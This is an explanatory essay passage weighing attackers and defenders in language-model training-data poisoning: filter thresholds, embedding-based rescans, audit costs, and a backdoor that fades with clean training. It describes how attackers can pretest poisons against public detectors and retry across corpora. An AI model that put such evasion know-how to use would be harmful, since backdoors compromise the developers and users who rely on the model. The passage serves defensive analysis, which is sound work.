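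An attacker therefore has to choose between planting few poisons, which a moderate filter can reduce below the number needed, and planting many, which a sample can reveal. The attacker doesn't face this choice if the detector can't recognise the poisons at all. Hu and colleagues give this as their second reason for pessimism, and it is the stronger one. They conclude that monitoring what the finished model does is a more practical defence, for example by restricting which commands an agent may run.

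### Who has the advantage

Souly and colleagues, like Anthropic, point out that the defender can inspect the corpus after the attacker has chosen the poisons. The defender can therefore use detectors that didn't exist when the attacker wrote them.

Repeating a scan is also cheap if the developer stores an embedding of each document during classification, as Essential AI suggests. At 1,000 two-byte numbers per document, the embeddings for the reference corpus would take 20 terabytes. When somebody discovers a new kind of poison, the developer could compare its embedding with all 10 billion stored ones in minutes instead of paying to read the corpus again. This works only for poisons whose embeddings differ from those of clean text.

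Acting after the attacker helps the defender less if the attacker has already tested the poisons on public detectors. The attacker can also try again, because developers collect new text for each new model. The defender gets little feedback, since an audit that misses every poison gives the same result as an audit of a clean corpus.

A developer who is willing to spend $24,000 on an audit should do it before training starts. A developer who finds poison then can remove it for the price of the search. After training, the developer has already spent the $62 million, and removing the poison from the corpus doesn't remove the backdoor from the model. Souly and colleagues found that further training on clean text slowly weakened their language-switching backdoor, at a rate that depended on how they had mixed in the poison.
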